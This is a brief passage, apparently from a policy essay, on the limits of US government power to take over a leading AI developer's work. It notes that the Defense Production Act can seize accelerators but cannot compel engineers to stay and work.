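Washington's treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence for this outcome, since it shows that officials will act against a leading developer and that courts may let them. But officials can stop a company from selling a model with a single letter, while running an AI project would require them to decide which experiments deserved computing time, and no agency has much practice at that. They would depend on the developers' own researchers, over whom the DPA gives them no power. The power to compel contracts expressly excludes employment contracts, so a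 president could order a company to hand over its accelerators, but not order its engineers to stay and use them.
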